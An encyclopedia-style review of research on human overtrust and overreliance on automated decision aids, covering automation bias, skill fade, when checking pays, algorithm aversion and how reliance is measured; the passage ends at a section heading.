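# Overtrust in automated decision support and whether people can take delegated decisions back

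## What overtrust is and what it means to take a decision back

A decision-support system, or decision aid, is software that ranks options, recommends one or makes a decision, while a person or organisation remains answerable for that decision. Examples include prescribing software, autopilots, credit-scoring systems and AI assistants. Overtrust means trusting such a system more than its performance warrants. People who overtrust a system tend to stop checking it and to follow it when it is wrong, and over time they may become unable to do the work without it.

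Much of the research grew out of work on control rooms and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation takes away the practice people need for when it fails. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished several ways of using automation badly. Also in the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran experiments on what they called automation bias, the tendency to use a system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

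### Trust and reliance

In 2013 a nurse at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills. Robert Wachter, the chief of hospital medicine there, said in an interview with UCSF (2015) that the correct dose was one. The World (2016) describes how it happened. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose looked like a lot. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. She scanned the bar code on the first pill, and the system showed 39 as the intended dose. Levitt wondered whether the boy was in some research programme, then unwrapped the pills and gave them to him. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He recovered, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015).

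Levitt relied on the system in the sense that she did what it indicated, but that doesn't establish that she trusted it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes what a person intends to do, but workload, self-confidence or lack of time can change what the person does. So people can rely on a system they do not much trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but preferred to use them anyway because doing so lowered their own professional risk. Levitt had doubts too, and had been at the hospital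 for only ten months.

Trust is well *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add that trust can be too coarse, as when a person trusts a whole system but only some of its functions deserve it. The bar-code scan, for example, can confirm that the pills match the order on file, but it doesn't check whether the order makes sense.

*Overreliance* is the behavioural failure. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, which is adopting a wrong output or delegating something to a system that should not have it. *Underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring a correct output. The UCSF case also involved a likely source of underreliance. The hospital's root cause analysis, as KevinMD reports it, listed "alert fatigue" among the staff, meaning that people see so many warnings that they stop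 heeding them. *Appropriate reliance* means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, case by case. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 94% of the time will usually be right, but is not relying on it appropriately.

Parasuraman and Riley define four related terms. *Use* means voluntarily turning automation on or off. *Misuse* means relying on it too much, which shows up as failed monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* means neglecting automation that could help, which they say is commonly due to false alarms. Designers make false alarms more likely when they ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software catches 99% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the safe ones. In 1,000 prescriptions it will raise about eleven alerts, ten of them false, so a pharmacist who dismisses all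 eleven will be right ten times. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator whatever tasks remain.

### Errors of commission and errors of omission

Overreliance produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Levitt made a commission error, as did pilots in an early simulator study by Mosier, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. An automated checklist advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. A pilot makes an omission error by letting the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, even though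 the altimeter clearly shows the drift.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether people would have missed such things even without an aid. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified simulation in which they tracked a target with a joystick, reported waypoints on a map and watched four gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Skitka had told the students with the aid that it made mistakes and that the other instruments never did.

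Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them, and only one student followed none. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%. Judging by these estimates, the students did not, on average, overtrust the aid, but they still overrelied on it.

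The aid also helped students respond correctly to more events, about 89 of the 100 against 84 for those without it. They were doing a simplified task for course credit, so we can infer little about airline pilots from these rates. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, similarly found that correct alerts cut prescribing errors among final-year medical students by 58.8%, while incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. Removing an aid because of the errors it causes can therefore be expected to bring back the errors it prevented.

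Researchers disagree about why people follow a wrong directive. Mosier and Skitka attribute it mainly to saving effort, with people relying on the system's cue instead of looking for themselves. Others attribute it to overtrust. Jovchevski and colleagues think both happen. They call it weak automation bias when people never consult the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when people have considered that evidence but follow the system anyway. Levitt's case seems closer to the strong kind, since she had noticed that the dose was odd. The distinction matters for remedies, because reminding people to look at the evidence does little if they have already looked at it.

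One objection to the strong kind is that a person who defers to a system with a good record may simply be sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with the example of a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, then defers to a scoring system that rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with this kind of irregular income, and so had a reason not to defer. That seems right about the officer, but the answer is less convincing for someone who doesn't know where the system is weak, and who may defer reasonably and still be wrong. Calling an act overreliance therefore means that the person followed bad advice, not necessarily that they were foolish to do so.

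### Degrees of delegation

A bar-code scan only informs a nurse, who still has to act. Other systems act by themselves. Engineers have graded the difference at least since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles at a distance, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places at the start of a line that runs through the levels of driving automation to current AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps. For agents, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the role that remains for the user:

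- An operator directs every action.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its work at any point.
- A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it fails or wants a go-ahead for something risky.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

When it comes to taking a decision back, a useful way to distinguish systems is by what happens if the person does nothing. If a system only gives advice, nothing happens until someone acts on it. If it needs approval, it also waits, but it has already worked out the decision, and a single click puts it into effect. If a person only supervises the system, it acts unless someone intervenes, so not paying attention has the same effect as consenting.

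These grades describe only the formal arrangement. An approver who approves everything has in practice handed over as much as an observer, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem at the approver level. They also leave open what should happen at the observer level after someone presses the off switch.

### Four ways of taking a decision back

The smallest step is an *override*, which means rejecting or changing one output while the system stays in use. Levitt only had to hold the pills back and telephone the pharmacy. A person overriding a system needs an independent reason to doubt the output, the authority to act on that doubt, and a willingness to accept the consequences, which can range from an awkward conversation to legal risk. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that such doctors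 could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

In a *takeover*, a person takes control of a task that is already running, usually within seconds or minutes. When a car's automation returns control to the driver, for example, the driver has to understand the situation and steer immediately. Skill at spotting bad advice doesn't help much if the driver reacts slowly or hasn't been watching the road.

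*Doing the task unaided after long use* may allow plenty of time, but it requires the skill to produce an answer, while an override requires only enough skill to doubt one. Ibrahim and colleagues draw a related distinction between overreliance, a failure on a particular occasion, and overdependence, a settled pattern of letting a system do what one could do oneself. Each can occur without the other. A newcomer can accept bad advice on the first morning, before any skill has had time to fade. A careful radiologist might catch every error the software makes for ten years and still become worse at reading scans unaided.

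*Withdrawal* means that an organisation removes the system from a task, and people or another process resume the work. One skilled nurse could not have withdrawn UCSF's electronic prescribing system after the overdose. The hospital would have needed order forms, staff to check them, and a way to reach the patient records held in the software. It would also have returned to a way of ordering drugs that KevinMD calls error-prone.

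*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. It does not require that anyone remain able to do the work once the system has stopped.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge described that gap in 1983. Writing about process plants, with examples from the flight deck, she criticized designers' habit of regarding the human operator as unreliable and automating as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection that comes down to watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

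An operator needs manual skill to take over a process. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may be a novice again when they have to take over. By then something has probably gone wrong, and the situation calls for unusual actions from a person who is more skilled and less busy than average.

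Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the result. They forget most of the theory they learn in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in a hurry has not had time to do this, and decides on minimal information.

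Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments, held that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can copy down figures without taking them in. Checking the computer's decisions is a more serious problem, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". The plant has a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. The operator can only ask whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designers considered inadequate.

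Good automation therefore makes the problem worse, because operators get less practice when a system rarely fails. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training if that wasn't possible, but acknowledged that a simulator can't reproduce faults no one has anticipated. Operators at one plant had found their own remedy by switching the process to manual on the night shift when no managers were present.

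The argument is strongest where events move fast. Bainbridge conceded at the end that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't hurried, and a doctor with a doubtful recommendation often has an hour that a pilot does not. Extra time lets a person catch up with the situation, but it helps much less if the person has lost the necessary skill or lacks knowledge that the system uses. Bainbridge gave no figures for how quickly skills fade, and the paper's evidence comes from operators of physical machinery, so applying the argument to diagnosis or office work was a conjecture that later researchers had to test.

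## How people decide whether to rely on a machine

The night-shift operators in Bainbridge's account had decided that running the plant by hand was worth the effort. People who use decision aids regularly make similar choices, often without much deliberation. The choice depends on how well they expect the system to do, how well they think they would do without it, and how much time and effort checking would take. Ibrahim and colleagues describe formal models of reliance that use similar factors: the perceived correctness of the system and of one's own answer, and the payoffs.

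*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes three ways the choice between an automatic and a manual option can go wrong. People may not realise that they have both options, may misjudge how useful each one is, or may knowingly pick the worse one.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant that developed faults during operation. Operators could use three automatic controllers or do the work by hand, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four such experiments.

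In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, Lee fitted a statistical model that predicted the use of the controllers from trust, self-confidence and each operator's lasting bias towards one mode or the other. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance. The third experiment replicated the result with different faults. In the fourth, operators monitored a controller more often when they distrusted it.

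Operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and automatic control when it was the other way round. Reliance therefore depends on the gap between the two, so two people who trust a system equally may use it quite differently. Lee and See cite a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another study they cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

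The model's good fit should be read with caution because it partly reflects inertia. People tend to keep doing what they were doing, so past behaviour alone predicts a good deal. In one of the plant studies, this inertia mainly favoured manual control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that very few operators switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort doesn't explain this. Operators did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. This suggests that people can take control back, at least when they have been running the plant themselves and the fault is obvious. It is weaker evidence that they would do so when a machine gives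 wrong but plausible advice.

Trust also affects what people learn about a machine. An operator who runs a pump by hand can't see how the automatic controller would have done, which Lee and See suggest may be why trust doesn't fully recover after a controller improves. A small initial difference in trust can then lead one person to use the automation all the time and another to avoid it. Muir and Moray found in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, which also gave them fewer chances to discover that they were wrong. It is less clear how trust first forms. Muir and Moray had found that it began as faith, but Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

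### When a check is worth making

Someone with a decision aid usually faces a narrower question than whether to switch it off, namely whether to check a particular output. Simple arithmetic gives a standard for judging this. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong output goes through, *d* the probability that a check catches the error, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the person pays *c* and still suffers the loss when the check misses the error, which comes to *c* + (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

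*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a system for assessing insurance claims gets 2% of them wrong, each undetected error costs $500, and a check costs $10 in staff time and catches 80% of errors. A check saves an average of 0.8 × 0.02 × $500 = $8, which is less than it costs, so skipping it is reasonable. Over 1,000 claims, a clerk who never checks lets through 20 errors, which cost $10,000. A clerk who always checks spends $10,000 on checking and still lets through about four errors, which cost another $2,000. If following a wrong output counts as overreliance, the first clerk has overrelied 20 times, even though never checking is $2,000 cheaper. Lee and See report a similar argument by Moray, that imperfect monitoring can be optimal when one accounts for the resources monitoring uses.

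This defence of the clerk fails if somebody else bears most of the loss. Suppose a wrong decision costs the claimant and the insurer $5,000 between them, of which the insurer pays $500. Counting everyone's losses, a check is worth $80 and costs $10. Counting only its own losses, the insurer gains $8 from the check, so it will still tell the clerk to skip it. The person checking may also have a reason besides time not to look for disagreements with the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work on NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk from prescription drugs, in which doctors who depart from its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers".

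In one experiment, people using an AI dashboard to select job candidates checked more when they were told about the AI's potential errors. Emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked. The experiment is one of 35 experimental studies, with 19,774 participants in all, that Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*.

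That second result concerns *p*, which people can easily misjudge. If the claims system is wrong 5% of the time, a check is worth $20, and a clerk who believes the error rate is 2% loses an average of $10 on each check they skip. Romeo and Conti describe several ways people come to hold such mistaken beliefs. People carry over trust from one AI system to the next, which they seldom do between human colleagues. They rely more on a system, and make more errors, if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. In one study, people with moderate knowledge of AI overrelied more than those who knew very little or a great deal.

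An average error rate can also be misleading, because *p* is the chance of error in the particular case. A system that is wrong 2% of the time overall may be wrong 30% of the time when it recommends something bizarre, and checking such a recommendation would be worth $120. The nurse at UCSF therefore had good reason to phone the pharmacy about the 39 pills, however reliable the software usually was.

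Misjudging *p* doesn't explain all overreliance. Skitka's students thought their aid was wrong about 18% of the time, three times the true rate, and still followed most of its wrong directives. Perhaps they had little to lose, or were too busy with the joystick to look at the gauges. The rule also leaves out the chance that a check will lead a person to reject a correct output. If the clerk wrongly rejects 1% of the correct decisions, and each of these errors costs $500, the $8 gain falls by about $4.90.

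### A test with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh costs and benefits in roughly this way, in five studies with 731 online participants. Each participant had to pick the right exit from a maze with four possible exits, using a suggestion from a simulated AI that was correct 80% of the time. Some participants also got an explanation showing the path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could spot the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

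In the first study, people who saw only the suggestion overrelied more on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the path made no clear difference on either, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. It did reduce overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50). This fits the idea that people rely less on a machine when checking it takes less effort, since a highlighted path saves much more effort in a large maze than in a small one. In the second study, people overrelied more with written directions ("left, up, right") than with highlighting, and no less than with no explanation. A third, exploratory study turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it.

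In the fourth study, participants overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This may be the most informative result, because the bonus didn't change the difficulty of the maze or the accuracy of the AI. In the fifth, participants could work with the suggestion alone for 100 credits or get an explanation as well for less pay. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation.

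When someone accepts a wrong exit in a huge maze, the overreliance score doesn't distinguish between skipping the check and trying it but failing. The stakes were also low, and the explanations exposed errors more reliably than real ones do. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to minimize the influence of trust by withholding the AI's accuracy and giving no feedback during the test. Their results are therefore good evidence that effort and reward affect reliance, but they can't show that trust matters less.

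### When professionals rely on an aid

Accountants and doctors, unlike maze solvers, have expertise of their own. In 1998 the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the *theory of technology dominance* to explain when such people rely on intelligent aids. They wanted to know why the large professional services firms had nearly abandoned the expert systems they had championed a decade earlier. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory's eight propositions and adds to them.

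Four propositions concern reliance, which the theory treats as the degree to which a person incorporates the aid's processes and outputs into their own judgement.

- Among people with low to moderate experience, those with less experience rely on an aid more.
- People rely on an aid more when the task is complex. The 2022 version restricts this to users with moderate to high experience.
- Experienced people facing a complex task rely on an aid more if they are familiar with it.
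- They also rely on it more if its way of working through the problem fits their own.

Sutton and colleagues report strong support for these propositions, though few studies have tested them together. In the two experiments that came closest, every participant reported high familiarity with the aid, so the researchers couldn't assess the role of familiarity. A later study of archived decisions supported all four.

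The theory predicts that relying on the aid improves decisions when the user's expertise matches the aid's, but that when the user is less expert than the aid, the risk of a poor decision rises as the user's expertise falls. In terms of the checking rule, a novice's check takes longer and catches less, so the people who rely on the aid most are the least able to notice its mistakes.

The last two propositions are that, in the long run, continued use of an aid erodes the user's skill and widespread use slows the growth of knowledge in the whole profession. Sutton and colleagues suggest this might happen because novices concentrate on getting through the work and never build a deep understanding of it, experts lose practice in the cases they leave to the system, and the profession stops discussing how to do the work better. If they are right, *d* falls over the years, and a check that was once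 worth making no longer is. However, the evidence for the reliance propositions doesn't establish this, because people could rely on an aid as the theory describes and still keep their skills.

### Algorithm aversion

People also reject systems that would serve them better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were especially averse to it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

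In a later set of three studies, *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2018), the same researchers let participants choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes participants could make. A limited ability to change a system's output can thus make people more willing to use it. This helped participants because the algorithm was good, but the same feature might lead people to rely too much on a poor one.

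Aversion is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, citing the widespread use of services such as Google Search, Netflix, OkCupid and the automated financial adviser Betterment. High initial expectations may help reconcile the two findings. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and others in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one before they had seen either at work. Someone who expects near-perfection has little reason to check until the first visible error, and may then overreact to it. In that research, explaining why the aid might err restored participants' trust in it, although they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

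### A mental shortcut or too much trust

Effort and trust are also competing explanations for automation bias. Mosier and Skitka explain it as a shortcut, drawing on the idea that people are "cognitive misers" who avoid mental effort where they can. The rival account attributes it to overtrust.

Trust and a dislike of effort are hard to tell apart by watching whether people check, because either can make them skip the check. In the checking rule, trust lowers the *p* a person has in mind, while a dislike of effort raises *c*. Lyell's medical students looked up less of the information they could have used to verify the prescribing software's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues take this as a sign of the weak kind of automation bias, where people never consult the contrary evidence, but the students might have looked up less because they trusted the software.

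Cases where people already have contrary evidence are more informative. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. Doing so improved 29 estimates and worsened 38. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts had already formed a view, so a wish to save effort is a less plausible explanation. But they may have been unsure of themselves, and the experiment didn't control for confidence.

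A trust game by Klingbeil and others comes closer to isolating trust in AI. Players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, then received advice. Among those who had judged the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. Both kinds of advice take the same effort to read, so the idea that people follow advice as a mental shortcut does not easily explain the difference.

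Evidence from Skitka's group suggests that the trust and attention accounts apply under different conditions. When all the relevant information was easy to see, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to comply with a wrong recommendation. In a later study this relation was weak, and the researchers concluded that attention and effort matter more when information is harder to get. Romeo and Conti likewise find that neither trust nor attention is a sufficient explanation. In one study they review, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variance in reliance. Three others found no automation bias. In one of these, on decisions about teachers' contracts, participants tended to follow the algorithm's advice when it agreed with their stereotypes about ethnic minorities. Neither account predicts this, because advice that fits a stereotype comes from the same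 system as other advice and is no easier to check.

A better test would vary effort and trust separately. Researchers could vary how hard the contrary evidence is to reach while telling everyone the same thing about the system's accuracy, then keep the effort constant and vary what they say about accuracy. If the shortcut account is right, errors should fall sharply once the evidence takes no effort to see. If overtrust is the cause, many errors should remain, but fewer when people learn how often the system fails. Researchers would also need to record each person's answer and confidence before showing the advice, to tell overtrust from sensible deference. Recording what people looked at wouldn't be enough, because someone can look at a gauge without taking in the reading. Asking people what the evidence showed before they make their final choice would help, though the question might make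 them more careful.

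## How overreliance is measured

The simplest way to find out what a person would have answered without advice is to ask them before they see it. In a *two-step* design, a person answers a question, sees the system's advice and then answers again. The study in which 28 pathology experts estimated tumour cells alone and then with an AI used this design. In a *one-step* design, the person sees the question and the advice together and answers once.

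A two-step study shows which answers changed after the advice and whether each change helped, while a one-step study shows only whether the final answer matches the advice. If a doctor and an AI both miss a fracture in a one-step study, researchers can't tell whether the AI misled the doctor or the doctor would have missed it anyway. They can add a second group that works without the aid, as Skitka did in the flight simulation, and compare the error rates. This comparison gives the aid's average effect but doesn't identify which decisions the aid changed.

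The two-step design has drawbacks too. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many workplaces never ask for an independent answer before showing the AI's. Committing to an answer also makes people think about the case, which they might not do if they saw the AI's answer first. A two-step study may therefore understate how much people overrely in ordinary work. Schoeffer and colleagues describe how Tejeda and others tried to avoid this by building a model that infers how people use advice in a one-step task, then testing its predictions in experiments.

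### A worked example

Suppose a doctor judges whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture, then sees an AI's judgement and answers again. The doctor's first answer and the AI's are both right for 60 X-rays. Only the doctor's is right for 10, only the AI's is right for 20, and both are wrong for the other 10. Alone, the doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%.

After seeing the advice, the doctor keeps every answer that the AI agrees with. Of the 20 X-rays that only the AI got right, the doctor switches to the correct answer on 14. Of the 10 that only the doctor got right, the doctor keeps the correct answer on 4 and gives it up on 6.

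| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 |
| Weight of advice | distance from first answer to final answer ÷ distance from first answer to advice | 0.67 on average, over the 30 disagreements |
| Overreliance rate | cases of following wrong advice ÷ all cases of wrong advice | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 |
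| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | correct answers kept ÷ cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 |
| Final accuracy | correct final answers ÷ all cases | 78 ÷ 100 = 0.78 |

The agreement fraction of 0.90 overstates how much the doctor relied on the AI, because the two had already agreed about 70 of the X-rays. The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only disagreements, but it doesn't distinguish the 14 good switches from the 6 bad ones.

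The weight of advice is meant for numerical estimates. If someone values a house at $300,000, sees an AI's valuation of $400,000 and settles on $375,000, the weight of advice is 75,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.75. For yes-or-no answers, it is 1 if the person switches to the AI's answer and 0 if they don't, so its average over the disagreements is the switch fraction. It also doesn't measure whether the advice was accurate. Because the formula uses absolute distances, someone who moved away from the AI's valuation, from $300,000 to $225,000, would also score 0.75.

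*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because an unchanged final answer then doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

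Studies should report both scores, because something that raises one can lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than people whose explanations only described features of the case, but a lower RSR than people who got no explanation. The confidence intervals were very wide (0.3% to 32.9% for the difference in RAIR), so the size of this trade-off is uncertain.

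A combined score can also improve without people getting better at judging advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without (40.0%).

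RSR also often depends on very few cases. Here it depends on ten X-rays, and a standard 95% confidence interval around 4 out of 10 runs from about 12% to 74%. The better the AI, the fewer such cases there are. Researchers can get more by adding more bad advice to a test. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that could spot fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of those participants saw. People who see that many errors may behave differently from people whose system rarely fails.

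### Three figures for the same behaviour

The doctor's overreliance rate in the table is 80%, because the doctor ended up agreeing with 16 of the AI's 20 wrong judgements. But the doctor had already misread ten of those 20 X-rays before seeing any advice. The doctor read the other ten correctly at first and then switched to the AI's wrong judgement on six of them, so the rate for those X-rays is 60%, which equals 1 − RSR. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives a third formula, which divides the same six cases by all 30 initial disagreements, for a rate of 20%.

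The best figure depends on the question. A hospital that employs the doctor to catch the AI's errors should look at the 80%, since 16 of the 20 errors get through. The 60% shows how often the doctor gives up a correct answer because of the AI's advice. The 20% is harder to interpret because it depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. It would fall if the AI improved, even if the doctor became no better at resisting bad advice.

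A one-step study can produce the 80% but not the 60%. Schoeffer and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, researchers can work out how much correct and incorrect advice people followed from three overall figures: the AI's accuracy, the share of its advice that people followed, and their final accuracy. The share of cases in which people followed correct advice is

(final accuracy + share of advice followed + AI accuracy − 100%) ÷ 2

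In the example this is (78 + 90 + 80 − 100) ÷ 2 = 74%. The doctor therefore followed 74 correct judgements and 16 wrong ones, and overrode 6 correct judgements and 4 wrong ones. The calculation can't show that the doctor would have got ten of those 16 cases wrong anyway.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experimental studies of appropriate reliance and found three competing views of how to score it. They differ in how they treat cases like the ten X-rays that both the doctor and the AI got wrong:

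- The *traditional* view, in 10 studies, looks only at the advice and the final answer, so it counts these cases as overreliance.
- The *appropriateness* view, also in 10 studies, uses RAIR and RSR and leaves them out.
- The *dominance* view, in 2 studies, asks whether the technology's influence on people is beneficial or detrimental, and calls these cases "detrimental reliance".

The dominance view is the most complete of the three because it distinguishes all eight combinations of whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer are each right or wrong. Its vocabulary is confusing, though, because its term for switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "beneficial over-reliance". Most other researchers would call this appropriate reliance.

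Because of these differences, a reader can't safely compare overreliance rates from two papers without checking the formulas. Thirteen of the studies reported overreliance as a separate measure, and only eight reported underreliance. Twenty used a two-step design, but this partly reflects how Raees and Papangelis chose the studies. They required measures of appropriate reliance, and two of these, RAIR and RSR, need a first answer from the participant.

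A more serious limitation is that 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, mostly online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Rates from these studies may be too high for professionals if less experienced people rely on aids more, as the theory of technology dominance predicts. They could also be too low for professionals who are busier than the participants and have used a system for years, and we can't tell which from these studies.

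### Why trust questionnaires don't measure reliance

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than measuring how much they rely on it. Schemmer and colleagues did both. Their 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's verdict. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the verdict. Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale.

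The highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05), but barely changed RSR. Average trust was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so researchers who had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the highlighting made no difference.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a clearer link between how much people say they rely on an AI and how often they follow its recommendations (*r* = 0.425). But self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect reliance and may explain part of the rest.

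Even a perfect correlation between trust ratings and how often people switch to the AI's answer wouldn't show whether their reliance is appropriate, because a rating applies to the system as a whole, while appropriate reliance depends on which recommendations a person follows. Two doctors could report the same trust and both switch on 20 of the 30 disputed X-rays. One might switch on exactly the 20 where the AI is right, for a RAIR and an RSR of 1. The other might switch on 10 of those and on all 10 where the AI is wrong, for a RAIR of 0.5 and an RSR of 0.

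Questionnaires are still useful for measuring overtrust, which is an attitude. Researchers can ask people how accurate they think a system is and compare their answers with its actual accuracy. But as Skitka's students showed, the result may not predict behaviour well.

### Relying too much or relying in the wrong places

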